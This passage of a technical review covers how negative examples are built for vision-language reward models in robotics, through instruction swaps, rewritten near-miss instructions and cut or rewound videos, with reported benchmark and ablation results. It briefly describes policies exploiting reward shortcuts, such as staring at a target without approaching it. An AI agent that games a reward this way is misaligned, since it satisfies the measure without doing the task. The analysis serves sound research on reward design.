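In the first test, new policies had to learn six tasks that the reward models had not been trained on. Each policy received the model's reward plus a large bonus for success. The table shows the policies' success rates after the amount of training it takes to solve the task with Meta-World's own hand-written reward. In the second test, the models had to pick the one successful video out of six, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. The table includes RoboCLIP, an earlier contrastive model, and a policy that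 received only the success bonus.

| Reward | Loss | Policy success on unseen tasks | Successful video picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | Contrastive, plus a ranking term | 72% ± 11 | 80% |
| LOReL-style classifier | Binary cross-entropy | 59% ± 9 | 36% |
| RoboCLIP | Contrastive | 50% ± 12 | 46% |
| Success bonus only | None | 41% ± 8 | – |

Video-Language Critic did best on both tests, by a clear margin on the second, but the contrastive loss may not be the reason. Video-Language Critic received 12 frames of each video, while the classifier received two. The classifier's negatives also included reversed recordings. Video-Language Critic also had a ranking term, which penalises any drop in the score from one frame to the next during a successful video. In a separate set of picking tasks, that term alone raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4%.

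RoboCLIP is trained contrastively, yet policies learned less from it than from the classifier, which also counts against explaining the results by the loss alone. But RoboCLIP differs from both of the other models in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. The results favour Video-Language Critic as a complete system, but they don't show whether a contrastive loss beats cross-entropy on the same negatives.

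### How often a swap turns out to match

Every form of swapping assumes that two recordings with different instructions show different tasks. If task i makes up a share fᵢ of the recordings, two random recordings show the same task with probability

$$P(\text{same task})=\sum_i f_i^2$$

With 50 equally common tasks, the probability that two random recordings show the same task is 50 × 0.02², or 2%. In a batch of 64, each instruction is paired with 63 other recordings, and on average 1.3 of them show the task it describes. These pairs are wrongly labeled as negatives, and about 72% of instructions have at least one. If one task makes up half the recordings and 49 others share the rest equally, the probability rises to 25.5%, or about 16 false negatives per instruction.

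Comparing the text of the instructions catches only some of the swaps where the new instruction still fits the recording, because the same task can be worded in different ways. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to rephrase its instructions, which turned "put the mushroom in the metal pot" into, among other things, "Set the toadstool inside the iron cauldron." People also vary their wording. In a random sample of 20 instructions from the LEARN data, three ask for little more than climbing down a ladder, each in different words. If that share held across the whole dataset, a random swap would give a clip of someone climbing down a ladder a fitting instruction about 15% of the time.

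*DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws its negatives uniformly from all instructions in the data. The paper also introduces a small grid world, in which up to 512 numbered instructions point to only ten goals, to study how policies cope with ambiguous instructions. The same setup illustrates the problem with swaps. If replacements were drawn from all 512 instructions, excluding only the original, about 10% would still have the same goal.

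Random repeats do little damage when they are rare. With 50 equally common tasks and cross-entropy, the score that minimizes the loss for a correct match is still 0.98, and the match's ranking does not change. Instructions that partly overlap, such as "pick up the marker" and "pick up the blue marker", can do more harm. A video recorded for the second instruction also satisfies the first, and a video recorded for the first may show a marker of any colour, including blue.

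Suppose 100 of 1,000 recordings show a robot picking up a blue marker and another 100 show it picking up a black one. Annotators always call the black one "the marker". They call the blue one "the blue marker" in 90 recordings and "the marker" in the other 10. "Pick up the marker" is then the instruction for 110 recordings, and 1,000 random swaps will pair it with a blue-marker video about 11 times. The positives contain only 10 such pairs, so the score that best fits the data is 10/21, or 0.48. For a black-marker video with the same instruction, it is 0.90.

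Both videos do what the instruction asks, but a system like AGILE, which requires a score above 0.5, would reward only the one with the black marker. Excluding identical instructions hardly helps, because most of the 11 swaps come from recordings whose own instruction says "blue". The score depends on how people usually describe a video, and people tend to include more detail than a true description needs.

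Discarding swaps whose two instructions have similar meanings would remove many false labels, but it might also remove the pairing of an "open the left drawer" video with "open the right drawer", one of the most useful negatives in the set. Adding paraphrases as extra positives, as Kwok and colleagues do, teaches the model that different wordings can describe the same behaviour, but it leaves other recordings of the same task in the batch.

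CoVer's swaps have a related problem with movements. The arm reaches forward at the start of many tasks, so a movement from another recording may be suitable. This could partly explain why CoVer rejected 22% of recorded movements in a test of telling them from randomly drawn ones.

### Most swaps are too easy

Suppose a dataset covers 24 scenes, each a kitchen or a table, equally often, and no two share any objects. A random swap pairs a recording with an instruction from a different scene 23 times out of 24. The instruction then usually names an object that isn't in the picture, so a model can reject the pair without knowing what the robot did or what the verb means.

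Training gives the model a strong incentive to check only whether the named object is in view. All the positives pass this check, and so do 1/24 of the negatives. The loss is lowest when the model scores pairs that pass at 1/(1 + 1/24), or 0.96, and pairs that fail at 0. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.17, compared with 1.39 for a model that gives every pair the same score, which is an 87% reduction. But a robot in training stays in one scene, where the drawer is always in view, so it would get 0.96 for opening the drawer, for closing it and for sitting still.

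Alakuijala and colleagues ran into this problem when measuring progress during development. Their models could match many captions to videos just by connecting the objects in the caption with those in the scene, so the usual retrieval scores were a poor measure of whether a model recognised success. They built 19 harder test cases, each with several videos that began from an identical arrangement. The robot grasped a different object in each video, and only one was correct.

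Fan and colleagues found that when a task involved a stationary target, such as a portal, an agent trained on such a reward could learn to stare at the target without going any closer. Rewarding increases in MineCLIP's probability worked better for these tasks, because an unchanging view then gets no reward. This discourages staring but does not train MineCLIP to recognise the action.

Luo and colleagues tested Robometer, a recent model whose training includes mismatched pairs, and found that it handled an easy distinction between instructions but not a finer one. They took videos of a robot that had been told to open the middle drawer and had the model score them again under other instructions. Every score fell sharply under an unrelated instruction. Under an instruction to open the upper drawer, scores hardly changed for videos in which the robot did open the upper drawer, and they rose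 for videos in which it opened the middle one.

Subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one did not help. By that measure, a randomly chosen success ranked above a randomly chosen wrong-drawer attempt only 19% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Luo and colleagues conclude that the training data would need examples of the same action on a different object, which swaps between scenes rarely provide.

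Some models fail even on easy mismatches. *ProgressCompass* (2026) describes a test that pairs videos with instructions from an unrelated domain, so the correct progress is zero throughout. On a scale where 100 means a finished task, three existing models were off by 25, 33 and 49 points on average. A fourth correctly returned zero, but it also gave a final score of −64 when the instruction matched the video. The test set contains only 15 altered pairs, only some of which are of this kind, but the errors are large enough to suggest that models can still learn from easy swaps.

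CoVer's training allows another shortcut. CoVer combines the image and the instruction into one representation before comparing it with the movements, so a swap replaces both. If the images in a batch all look different, the model can often find the right movement from the image alone. It needs the instruction only when two examples have similar images but different instructions.

The robot results suggest that CoVer uses the instruction to some extent. One task was to put a Red Bull can on a plate. The can is blue, and robot policies often take a red Coca-Cola can instead. With CoVer, the success rate rose from 6% to 51%. CoVer may have learned to tell the cans apart because its very large batches contained enough similar images, or because its image and text encoders had already learned from web data.

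### Swapping within one scene

The obvious remedy is to take the wrong instruction from another recording made in the same scene. "Close the drawer" and "open the drawer" then both refer to a drawer in the picture, so the model has to use what happened to the drawer to distinguish them.

Myers and colleagues do this with very little extra work. Their model, GRIF, learns to match an instruction with the change between a recording's first and last images, so that a robot policy can use the result as its goal. Each batch contains 256 recordings. Half come from a shuffled list, and half come in the dataset's stored order, which keeps recordings from the same scene together. According to the paper, ordinary shuffling would mostly teach the model to tell tasks apart by the objects present.

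The argument is sound, but the paper includes no comparison with fully shuffled batches. GRIF followed new instructions better than the methods it was compared with, which often reached for the wrong object. But it differed from them in other ways, including its use of a pretrained image-and-text model, so its success is weak evidence that the batches helped.

The best controlled evidence comes from outside robotics. In the speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues, accuracy was higher when the wrong continuations came from the same speaker. In navigation, *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (2020) reports that the choice of path and instruction pairs was critical to performance. But its wrong paths came from another model's attempts to follow the same instruction, so they resemble policy rollouts more than swaps.

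Drawing negatives from one scene also produces more false labels. Suppose GRIF's 24 environments were equally common and each had ten equally common tasks. In a fully shuffled batch of 256, each instruction would be paired with about 10 useful negatives from its own scene and one other recording of its own task. An instruction in the ordered half would be paired with about 119 useful negatives and 13 other recordings of its task. False labels would rise from 0.4% to 5% of the row, and the contrastive loss would concentrate on them because the model should give them high scores. If the operators had recorded the same task several times in a row, the share would be higher still.

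A shared scene doesn't remove every shortcut either. If the drawer is shut in the first frame, the recording is more likely to show the robot opening it than closing it, so the model can predict the instruction before the robot moves. To prevent this, recordings of different tasks have to start from the same arrangement, as they do in Alakuijala and colleagues' 19 test cases. A simulator can produce such recordings easily, but in a real kitchen somebody has to put everything back before each one.

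## Near-miss instructions: rewriting the command so that a success falls short

Researchers can turn a successful video into a negative example by changing only the instruction, without resetting the kitchen. For example, a recording of a robot opening the left drawer becomes a negative when paired with the instruction "open the right drawer". The positive and the negative share every pixel, including the starting arrangement, so a model cannot tell them apart without using the instruction.

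### Models that ignore word order

The idea comes from work on models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained contrastively on images and captions from the web. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed such models an image with two captions that used the same words in different roles, for example "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP responded to the words in a caption but made little use of their order. It chose the right caption in 63% of about 24,000 tests of relations and 62% of about 29,000 tests of which attribute belongs to which object, where guessing would be right half the time.

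When the researchers shuffled the words of every caption in two standard test sets, most models matched captions to images almost as well as before. The paper traces this weakness to the negative examples. A random wrong caption rarely contains the same words as the right one, so training hardly ever penalises a model for ignoring word order.

Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds a rewritten caption for every original one. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives or verb phrases in caption lᵢ to make a negative lᵢ⁻. In the notation used for swaps, the half of the contrastive loss that picks a caption for each image becomes

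$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{u(b_i,l_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u(b_i,l_j)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u(b_i,l_j^{-})}}$$

The half of the loss that trains the model to pick an image for each caption omits the rewritten captions, because they have no matching image. NegCLIP also adds similar-looking images to each batch. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes.

CLIP itself has this weakness. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that, on artificial scenes, CLIP chose the correct caption over a swapped one 50% to 56% of the time. Yet a simple classifier that used only CLIP's encoding of the image could name a given object's attribute at least 95% of the time. The image encoding therefore contains the information, but CLIP makes little use of it when comparing image and text.

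*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) tested five CLIP-type models on Winoground, a set of 400 items with two images and two captions each. To pass an item, a model must prefer the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Random scores would pass about 17% of items, and these models passed 7% to 12%. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that processes image and text together and generates an answer, passed 30%. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 exceeds human performance on Winoground under a different rule, which compares the correct pairing as a whole with the swapped one. Poor use of word order is therefore no longer typical of all image-text models, but it remains a risk for reward models built on CLIP.

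The Winoground results also show a limit of rewritten captions. One CLIP model preferred the right caption for both images in 31% of items, but the right image for both captions in only 11%. In 60% of the items where it failed to choose the right images, the two correct pairs had a higher total score than the two incorrect ones, and the model failed because one image scored too high with both captions. NegCLIP's extra negatives cannot correct this, because they enter only the half of the loss that compares captions for a single image, which doesn't change when all of that image's scores rise by the same amount.

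### How RoboReward makes its negatives

RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, brings rewritten instructions to robot recordings and gives them grades. The starting material is up to 1,200 successful recordings from each dataset they took from Open X-Embodiment. Each recording goes through four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, receives one frame per second and the original instruction. It describes the starting scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
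2. Working from that description, GPT-5 mini plans instructions that the same video would satisfy to different degrees, from grade 1 to grade 4.
3. Qwen3-4B, a small language model that works only with text, writes one instruction of fewer than 25 words for each grade.
4. GPT-5 mini checks each instruction and grade against the video. The pipeline discards examples that fail and regenerates inconsistent sets.

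The grades follow a fixed rubric, which considers only the final state.

| Grade | Name | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No success | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | Minimal progress | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Partial completion | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed |
| 4 | Near completion | Right place and intent, but one minor requirement missed |
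| 5 | Perfect completion | All requirements met |

In the paper's example, a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. For the rewritten instruction "place pepper in the shelf", the video counts as partial progress because the robot handled the pepper. For "clean the pot on the stove", it counts as no success.

The partial grade for the shelf is debatable. A pepper in a pot may be no closer to the shelf than a pepper on the table, so the grade reflects how similar the new instruction is to the old one as well as what the robot achieved. A robot trained on such grades would receive some reward for taking the right object to the wrong place.

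The pipeline also makes negatives by keeping the original instruction and clipping the video so that it ends at a preset early, middle or late point. It checks the lower grade in the same way.

Lee and colleagues chose grades over yes-or-no labels after an experiment with simulated robot arms, in which policies learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success. Across several versions of the reward model, accuracy on held-out recordings correlated with the success of the resulting policy (r = 0.83).

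The finished dataset has 54,135 examples: 45,072 for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. Of these, 9,337 come from RoboArena, a collection of real robot attempts that people scored. Lee and colleagues used the training set to fine-tune the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open image-and-text model.

### What the generated negatives contributed

The table shows how far, on average, the four-billion-parameter model's grades were from the correct ones after training on different mixtures. "RoboArena" covers only the real attempts. "Whole benchmark" is the equally weighted average of 23 parts, including RoboArena.

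| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus rewritten instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus rewritten instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Adding rewritten instructions lowered the error on the whole benchmark by 0.375, and adding clips lowered it by another 0.230. With rewritten instructions but no clips, the model was still slightly worse than the original Qwen3-VL, probably because every demonstration in its training data ended with a finished task, while the benchmark includes unfinished ones. Lee and colleagues did not test clips without rewritten instructions, so the rewriting might lower the error by less than 0.375 when clips are already included.

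The generated negatives did not improve results on RoboArena, perhaps because every mixture already contained 7,337 real attempts from the same robot platform. They might also teach a model little about how robots really fail. Testing this would require training a model on only the demonstrations and generated negatives, then evaluating it on RoboArena.

The gain on the other 22 parts of the benchmark is somewhat overstated because the same pipeline made them. A person checked every test example and discarded those with unjustified grades, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but doesn't make the failures more varied. The checker also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting each grade, which could have influenced some decisions.

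GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage of its own because it had filtered the examples, which made those on which it disagreed with the grade less likely to reach the test. It came second of 22 models, with an error of 0.691, compared with 0.811 for the larger GPT-5. The filtering probably does not fully explain this result, since GPT-5 mini also had a lower error than GPT-5 on RoboArena, 0.862 compared with 1.028.

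### Results on robots and against newer models

Training on a real robot is a more independent test, because the robot produces the failures itself. Besides the drawer task, Lee and colleagues had an arm pick up a toy monkey and put it on a yellow towel. The starting policy succeeded in 5% of 20 trials. After training, it succeeded in 75% with human rewards, 50% with rewards from the larger RoboReward model and 10% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The reward models had not seen either task setting in training. This is good evidence for RoboReward as a whole, but the model was also trained on real failures from RoboArena, so the result can't be attributed to the rewritten instructions alone.

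Luo and colleagues later found that the larger RoboReward model made a mistake that near-misses ought to prevent. They gave it videos of a robot opening either the top or the middle drawer of a cabinet, all with the instruction "open the top drawer". The model's average grade was 4.83 when the robot opened the top drawer and 4.91 when it opened the middle one.

The prompts may be partly responsible. For grades 3 and 4, Lee and colleagues tell the planning model to keep the original target object and not to switch to another of the same kind. An instruction that names the wrong drawer can appear only at grades 1 and 2, where nothing requires one. If the prompts are part of the cause, always asking for one wrong-object instruction could help, provided the scene contains a second drawer.

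The larger RoboReward model ranked first on RoboReward's own benchmark in January 2026 with an error of 0.665, but two later papers reported lower errors. In October, *FLORA* (2026) reported 0.400 for its own reward model and 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. In November, *D&A* (2026) reported 0.63 for GPT-6 Astra using a method that separates describing a video from assessing it.

The two figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the test procedure makes a noticeable difference. So do the RoboArena errors for the two RoboReward models, which are 0.996 and 1.089 in *Robo2Process* (2026) but 0.768 and 0.806 in the original paper. Differences of a few hundredths between papers therefore mean little, but FLORA's lead is much larger.

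The training method matters too. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data alone and got an error of 0.75, compared with 0.845 for the smaller RoboReward model.

### When the rewritten instruction is true after all

Changing a word in the instruction does not always turn a success into a failure. If the robot puts the pepper in the pot and the pot is on the stove, the video also satisfies "put the pepper on the stove". Swapping the nouns in "put the fork next to the knife" changes which object the robot should move, but the final state is the same. And if the right drawer was shut throughout, a judge who considers only the final state would accept "close the right drawer" even though the robot never touched it.

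RoboReward's prompts guard against several such cases. They forbid instructions that follow from the original task or that the starting scene already satisfies. They also define left and right from the robot's base, or from the camera if the base is out of view. Without that rule, "open the right drawer" could be false from the robot's position but true from the position of a person facing it. The rule makes the labels consistent, but a user facing the robot will still mean the other drawer.

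Other errors come from the model that describes the video. If it omits that the robot also knocked a lid off the pot, the planner may propose "take the lid off the pot" as a failure. The final check can catch this, but GPT-5 mini both describes the video and runs the check, so it may miss the lid twice. *CounterAlign* (2026) similarly objects that generated instructions in general are costly and inherit their models' weaknesses in spatial and physical reasoning.

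These errors can do more harm than the occasional false label from a random swap, because a language model may make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose people wrote "put the pepper on the stove" for 10 videos of a pepper going into a pot, and the generator used that instruction as a negative for 30 similar videos. In a yes-or-no classifier with equal numbers of positives and negatives overall, the best-fitting score for this correct behaviour would be 10/40, or 0.25. More data of the same kind would not raise it.

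### Learning to detect the rewriting

Even if every label is right, a model can learn to recognise rewritten text instead of checking whether the text is true. In NegCLIP's training data, a rewritten caption is always a negative, so a model can lower its loss just by detecting the rewriting.

In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this by adding rewritten captions that were still true. For an image of a cutting board next to a pan, the false rewrite was "far from pan" and the true one was "near pan". A model passed if it scored both true captions above the false one. The table gives results for captions with a replaced word or phrase.

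| Model | Original caption above the false one | Both true captions above the false one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| DAC-LLM, trained on replaced words | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| People | 97% | 97% |

DAC-LLM looks far better than CLIP without the true rewrites, but including them removes most of its lead. On average, it even scored the true rewrites slightly lower than the false ones (0.131 versus 0.134).

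The natural fix is to include true rewrites as positives. Kamath and colleagues had a language model write one for each of 591,753 captions, then trained CLIP on these and the same number of false rewrites. This raised the pass rate slightly compared with training on the false rewrites alone, from 55.7% to 58.0% for replaced words and from 60.5% to 61.1% for swapped ones. Looser paraphrases did not help an earlier model, perhaps because they differed from the original in too many ways for the model to learn which small changes matter.

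RoboReward is partly protected against a reward model that grades by the style of an instruction. Clipped videos keep their original instructions but have low grades, so original wording does not guarantee a 5. Qwen3, which writes the new instructions, also corrects the spelling and grammar of the old ones, so the two are harder to tell apart. But the pipeline prompts Qwen3 for new instructions only at grades 1 to 4, so a reward model could learn to grade any instruction that reads like Qwen3's below 5. It would then undervalue a success when a user phrases the instruction that way. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of sensitivity to paraphrase.

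A simple way to look for such clues is to predict the labels from the text alone. Anudeep and Poddar did this for SugarCrepe, a set of generated near-miss captions. In the two categories where the false caption adds an object or an attribute, choosing the shorter caption without looking at the image was right about 99% of the time. If a similar rule could predict RoboReward's grades, the rewritten instructions would be teaching less about the video than they seem to.

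### Instructions that the scene rules out

In *Cartender*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use rewritten instructions to teach a driving system which requests are possible. A road recording contains only the manoeuvre the driver chose, so a system can imitate it from the view alone and ignore the instruction. They have a vision-language model propose other manoeuvres for the same scene, each with its own instruction. If the scene cannot support an instruction, such as a turn where there is nowhere to turn, the scene and instruction together become a negative example.

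These negatives are easier to make than RoboReward's because they don't require judging what the car did. But the classifier trained on them estimates only whether the scene permits the requested manoeuvre, not whether the car carried it out. Cartender uses this estimate to set how much the instruction influences the planned path. A separate reward compares the path with the instruction.

With the classifier in use, the car's planned path carried out 14% of infeasible instructions, compared with 53% when every instruction had full influence. In another test, however, the share of feasible instructions it carried out fell from 62% to 44%. Feasible instructions mislabeled as infeasible may have contributed to that drop. Reviewers checked 228 instructions labeled infeasible and could not confirm the label for 26 of them (11%).

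For feasible instructions, Chen and colleagues also constructed the path the car might have taken, which provided different behaviours from the same starting point. They tested the system with two feasible instructions for the same scene. A version that imitated only the recorded drives fulfilled both in 24% of cases. Adding the constructed paths raised this to 40%, and the full system reached 57%. The paths passed automatic checks of their motion, but these do not guarantee that a car could drive them without a collision.

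### Editing the behaviour instead

Researchers can also keep the instruction and change the behaviour slightly. This is easiest when the behaviour is text, as it is for language-model agents that use software tools to search, make bookings or calculate. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits in Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two attempts at the same task.

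One method starts from a high-scoring attempt and has a language model slightly change what the agent wrote, while leaving the record of tool calls and results as it was. For example, if a user lowers a travel budget halfway through and the agent adjusts its plan, the edited version might keep to the old budget. The text remains fluent and about the same length, so a reward model has to compare the plan with the conversation to find the fault.

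An edited attempt can turn out to be acceptable, just as an attempt can turn out to satisfy a rewritten instruction. Three language models that did not generate any of the attempts therefore score each one from 1 to 5. Large disagreements get a further review, and the researchers discard cases that remain unclear. Another model then compares the two attempts directly, and the pair stays in the test only if the result agrees with the label.

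Two people also independently judged a sample of 291 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. This shows that people can judge the pairs fairly consistently, but it is less direct evidence that the models' labels are right, because kappa here compares the two people with each other rather than with the models.

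Because small edits of this kind leave the tool record unchanged, they can produce a bad explanation or an outdated plan, but not the chain of events that follows a wrong tool call. Wang and colleagues take about 70% of their attempts from unedited runs by various models, 22% from edits by language models and 8% from rule-based changes such as a wrong number or a repeated failed call. Even with this mixture, all the types of reward model they tested had substantial difficulty, and accuracy fell sharply on long attempts.

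## Negatives made by cutting, reversing or rewinding successful recordings

Behaviour is harder to edit in video than in text, because adding one slip of the gripper would mean changing every later frame. The usual edits therefore keep each frame as recorded and change only which frames the model receives and in what order. The instruction keeps its original wording, so there is no rewritten text for the model to detect.

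Suppose a recording of a robot opening the left drawer has ten frames. The arm approaches in frames 1 to 3, the gripper closes on the handle in frame 4, and the drawer slides fully open in frames 5 to 7. In frames 8 to 10 the gripper lets go and the arm moves back. The table shows three ways to turn this success into a negative for "open the left drawer".

| Edit | Frames the model gets | What they show | Label |
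|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | 1 2 3 4 | The gripper takes the handle, and the video ends | A low grade |
| Swap the first and last images | 10, 1 | An open drawer, then a shut one | Non-matching |
| Play forwards, then backwards | 1 2 3 4 3 2 | The gripper takes the handle, lets go and backs away, as if it had slipped | Progress that rises to 0.4 and falls to 0.2 |

For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues cut successful recordings short to supply the unfinished attempts that a collection of demonstrations lacks. A model that estimates progress gets unfinished attempts from full recordings, because it scores each frame using only the frames up to that point, and its target stays below 1 until the last frame.

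### LOReL: swapping the first and last images

LOReL (2021) is the early example of reversal. Nair and colleagues started with 3,000 recordings of a robot arm practising at the desk for another project, often clumsily or aimlessly. Paid annotators wrote two commands for each recording, following guidelines to describe only what the robot had managed to do. If it tried to pick up the marker and missed, a good answer was "grasp next to the marker". Because this labelled failures at one task as successes at another, the researchers had positives for many commands but had to make the negatives themselves.

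The researchers first removed the recordings in which annotators saw the robot do nothing or couldn't tell what it was doing, which left 1,600. The finished system succeeded in 66% of trials without the removed recordings in its training data, but in only 26% with them.

In LOReL's classifier, one network processes the first and current images together, a frozen language model turns the instruction into a list of 768 numbers, and a few final layers combine the two into a score between 0 and 1. Each training batch balances positives with two kinds of negatives:

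- **Swapped:** the first and last images of a recording that has a different instruction.
- **Reversed:** the recording's own last image followed by its first, with its own instruction.

The swaps exclude only instructions with identical wording. "Open the left drawer" appears 140 times in the data and "open left drawer" 101 times, so some swaps between the two wrongly label a matching instruction as a negative.

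Nair and colleagues also label the positives loosely. In a recording of length T, they count any image from before αT paired with any image from after (1 − α)T as a success. On the real robot they set α to 0.25, which gives about 170 positive pairs from a 50-step recording instead of one. In simulation, where they had 50,000 recordings, they set α to 0 and used only the first and last images.

### What the reversed pairs changed

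Nair and colleagues tested the reversed pairs by training a second model without them and having the robot attempt five tasks with each model. Every figure in the table comes from ten trials.

| Instruction | With reversed pairs | Without reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the left drawer" | 90% | 30% |
| "Open the right drawer" | 40% | 0% |
| "Move the stapler" | 50% | 0% |
| "Reach the marker" | 70% | 70% |
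| "Reach the cabinet" | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 66% | 36% |

On the three tasks that require moving an object, successes fell from 18 out of 30 to 3 out of 30, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Results on the reaching tasks were the same, but a difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected in ten trials.

This is the expected pattern if the reward trained without reversed pairs mostly encoded where the arm ended up. That is enough for the reaching tasks, where a trial succeeds if the gripper comes within an inch of a marker or touches the cabinet. A drawer trial, however, succeeds only if the drawer moves at least an inch. A robot maximizing that reward would reach the marker but stop at the drawer handle without pulling. Nair and colleagues give a similar explanation, that reversed pairs help the reward capture progress over time and prevent overfitting to objects.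 The success rates can't confirm this, because stopping at the handle and never reaching it both count as failures.

The model can also reject some reversed pairs without using the drawer. If the arm starts across the desk and finishes at the handle, the reversed pair finishes with the arm across the desk, and the arm's position is enough to reject it. The drawer matters most in recordings where the arm starts and finishes in about the same place.

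In simulation, removing the reversed pairs lowered average success only from 56% to 55%, while removing the swapped instructions lowered it to 27%. Nair and colleagues attribute the small effect of reversal to the much larger dataset and to the scene, which always contained the same drawer, tap and two mugs.

The instructions probably mattered too. The simulated data include both opening and closing the drawer, so an ordinary swap can pair "open the drawer" with a drawer that closes. On the real desk, none of the 25 most common instructions asks only to close a drawer, so swaps rarely showed a drawer moving the wrong way. Reversal supplied those examples.

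### ReWiND: playing forwards, then backwards

Two images can show that a drawer ended up shut, but not that the robot grasped it and then lost its grip. ReWiND (2025) scores a whole video frame by frame. Zhang and colleagues train it on about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment and a small set from the robot's own setting, which has five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks. They assume all of these recordings show successes.

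The basic targets are still t/T for a matching video and 0 for an unrelated one, which the model gets 20% of the time. Separately, each video has an 80% chance of being rewound. To rewind one, the procedure picks a frame i at random, plays the video up to it, then plays k frames backwards and drops the rest. The loss for the edited video is

$$L_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},l)-\tfrac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],l)-\tfrac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

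where the square brackets join the forward part to the backward part. With the ten-frame drawer recording, i = 7 and k = 3, the drawer slides open and then shuts again:

| Position in the edited video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
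| Output of a model that counts frames | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A model that counts frames fits the original recording perfectly but has a loss of 0.56 on the rewound one. A model that estimates how far the drawer is open can fit both, because each image has the same target whenever it appears. In 10% of the rewound videos, only the last three frames run backwards, which provides training examples that come close to success.

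ReWiND marks only the first frame's position for the same reason. It combines the frames with a transformer, a type of network that needs some information about their order, for instance to tell pulling from pushing, and the mark shows where the sequence starts. The network might still infer how many frames it has received, but rewinding makes that number a poor predictor of the target.

### Evidence that rewinding helps

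Zhang and colleagues tested these choices on 17 simulated tasks that the model had not been trained on. For each task, they collected failures, near-successes and successes from policies at different stages of training. They used rank correlation to check whether the rewards put the three groups in the right order, with 1 meaning the order was right for every task. They also measured the average gap in reward between neighbouring groups and how well the rewards rose over time in successful demonstrations.

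| Measure | ReWiND | Without rewinding | With every frame's position marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of failures, near-successes and successes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Reward gap between neighbouring groups | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Rise over time in new demonstrations | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Swapping two neighbouring groups lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the drop from 0.82 to 0.56 is equivalent to one such swap in about nine more of the 17 tasks. Without rewinding, the model was not much better at this than LIV, a reward model that judges single images. After training on the same demonstrations, LIV had a correlation of 0.47 and a gap of 0.26.

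Marking every position improved the scores on successful demonstrations, where a later frame does mean more progress, but worsened them on the policies' attempts, so testing on demonstrations alone would have made the wrong design look better.

In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on real robots. They trained a progress model for folding T-shirts and another for unloading dishes, each with and without rewinding. The models then sorted 36 attempts at each task into successes, partial successes and failures. With rewinding, the shirt model classified 35 correctly, compared with 30 without it, and the dish model classified 30 correctly, compared with 27.

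Most of the improvement came from recognising more failures. Rewinding raised the number of failures recognised, out of 12, from nine to 12 for shirts and from eight to 11 for dishes. However, the dish model recognised only ten of 12 successes, down from all 12 without rewinding. Error on held-out demonstrations hardly changed for either task.

Policies trained with ReWiND's rewards also performed well. On eight new simulated tasks, they reached a typical success rate of 79%, about twice that of policies trained with Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. But Zhang and colleagues' ablation covers only the reward model's scores, so it is unclear how much rewinding contributed to these results.

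The success bonus also protected these policies from some of the reward model's mistakes. In simulation, the bonus was 200, more than a policy could earn over a 128-step episode from progress scores between 0 and 1. A policy therefore earned more by finishing the task than by hovering near the goal for a high progress score. But policies trained on the bonus alone almost never succeeded.

### When a reversed success is still a success

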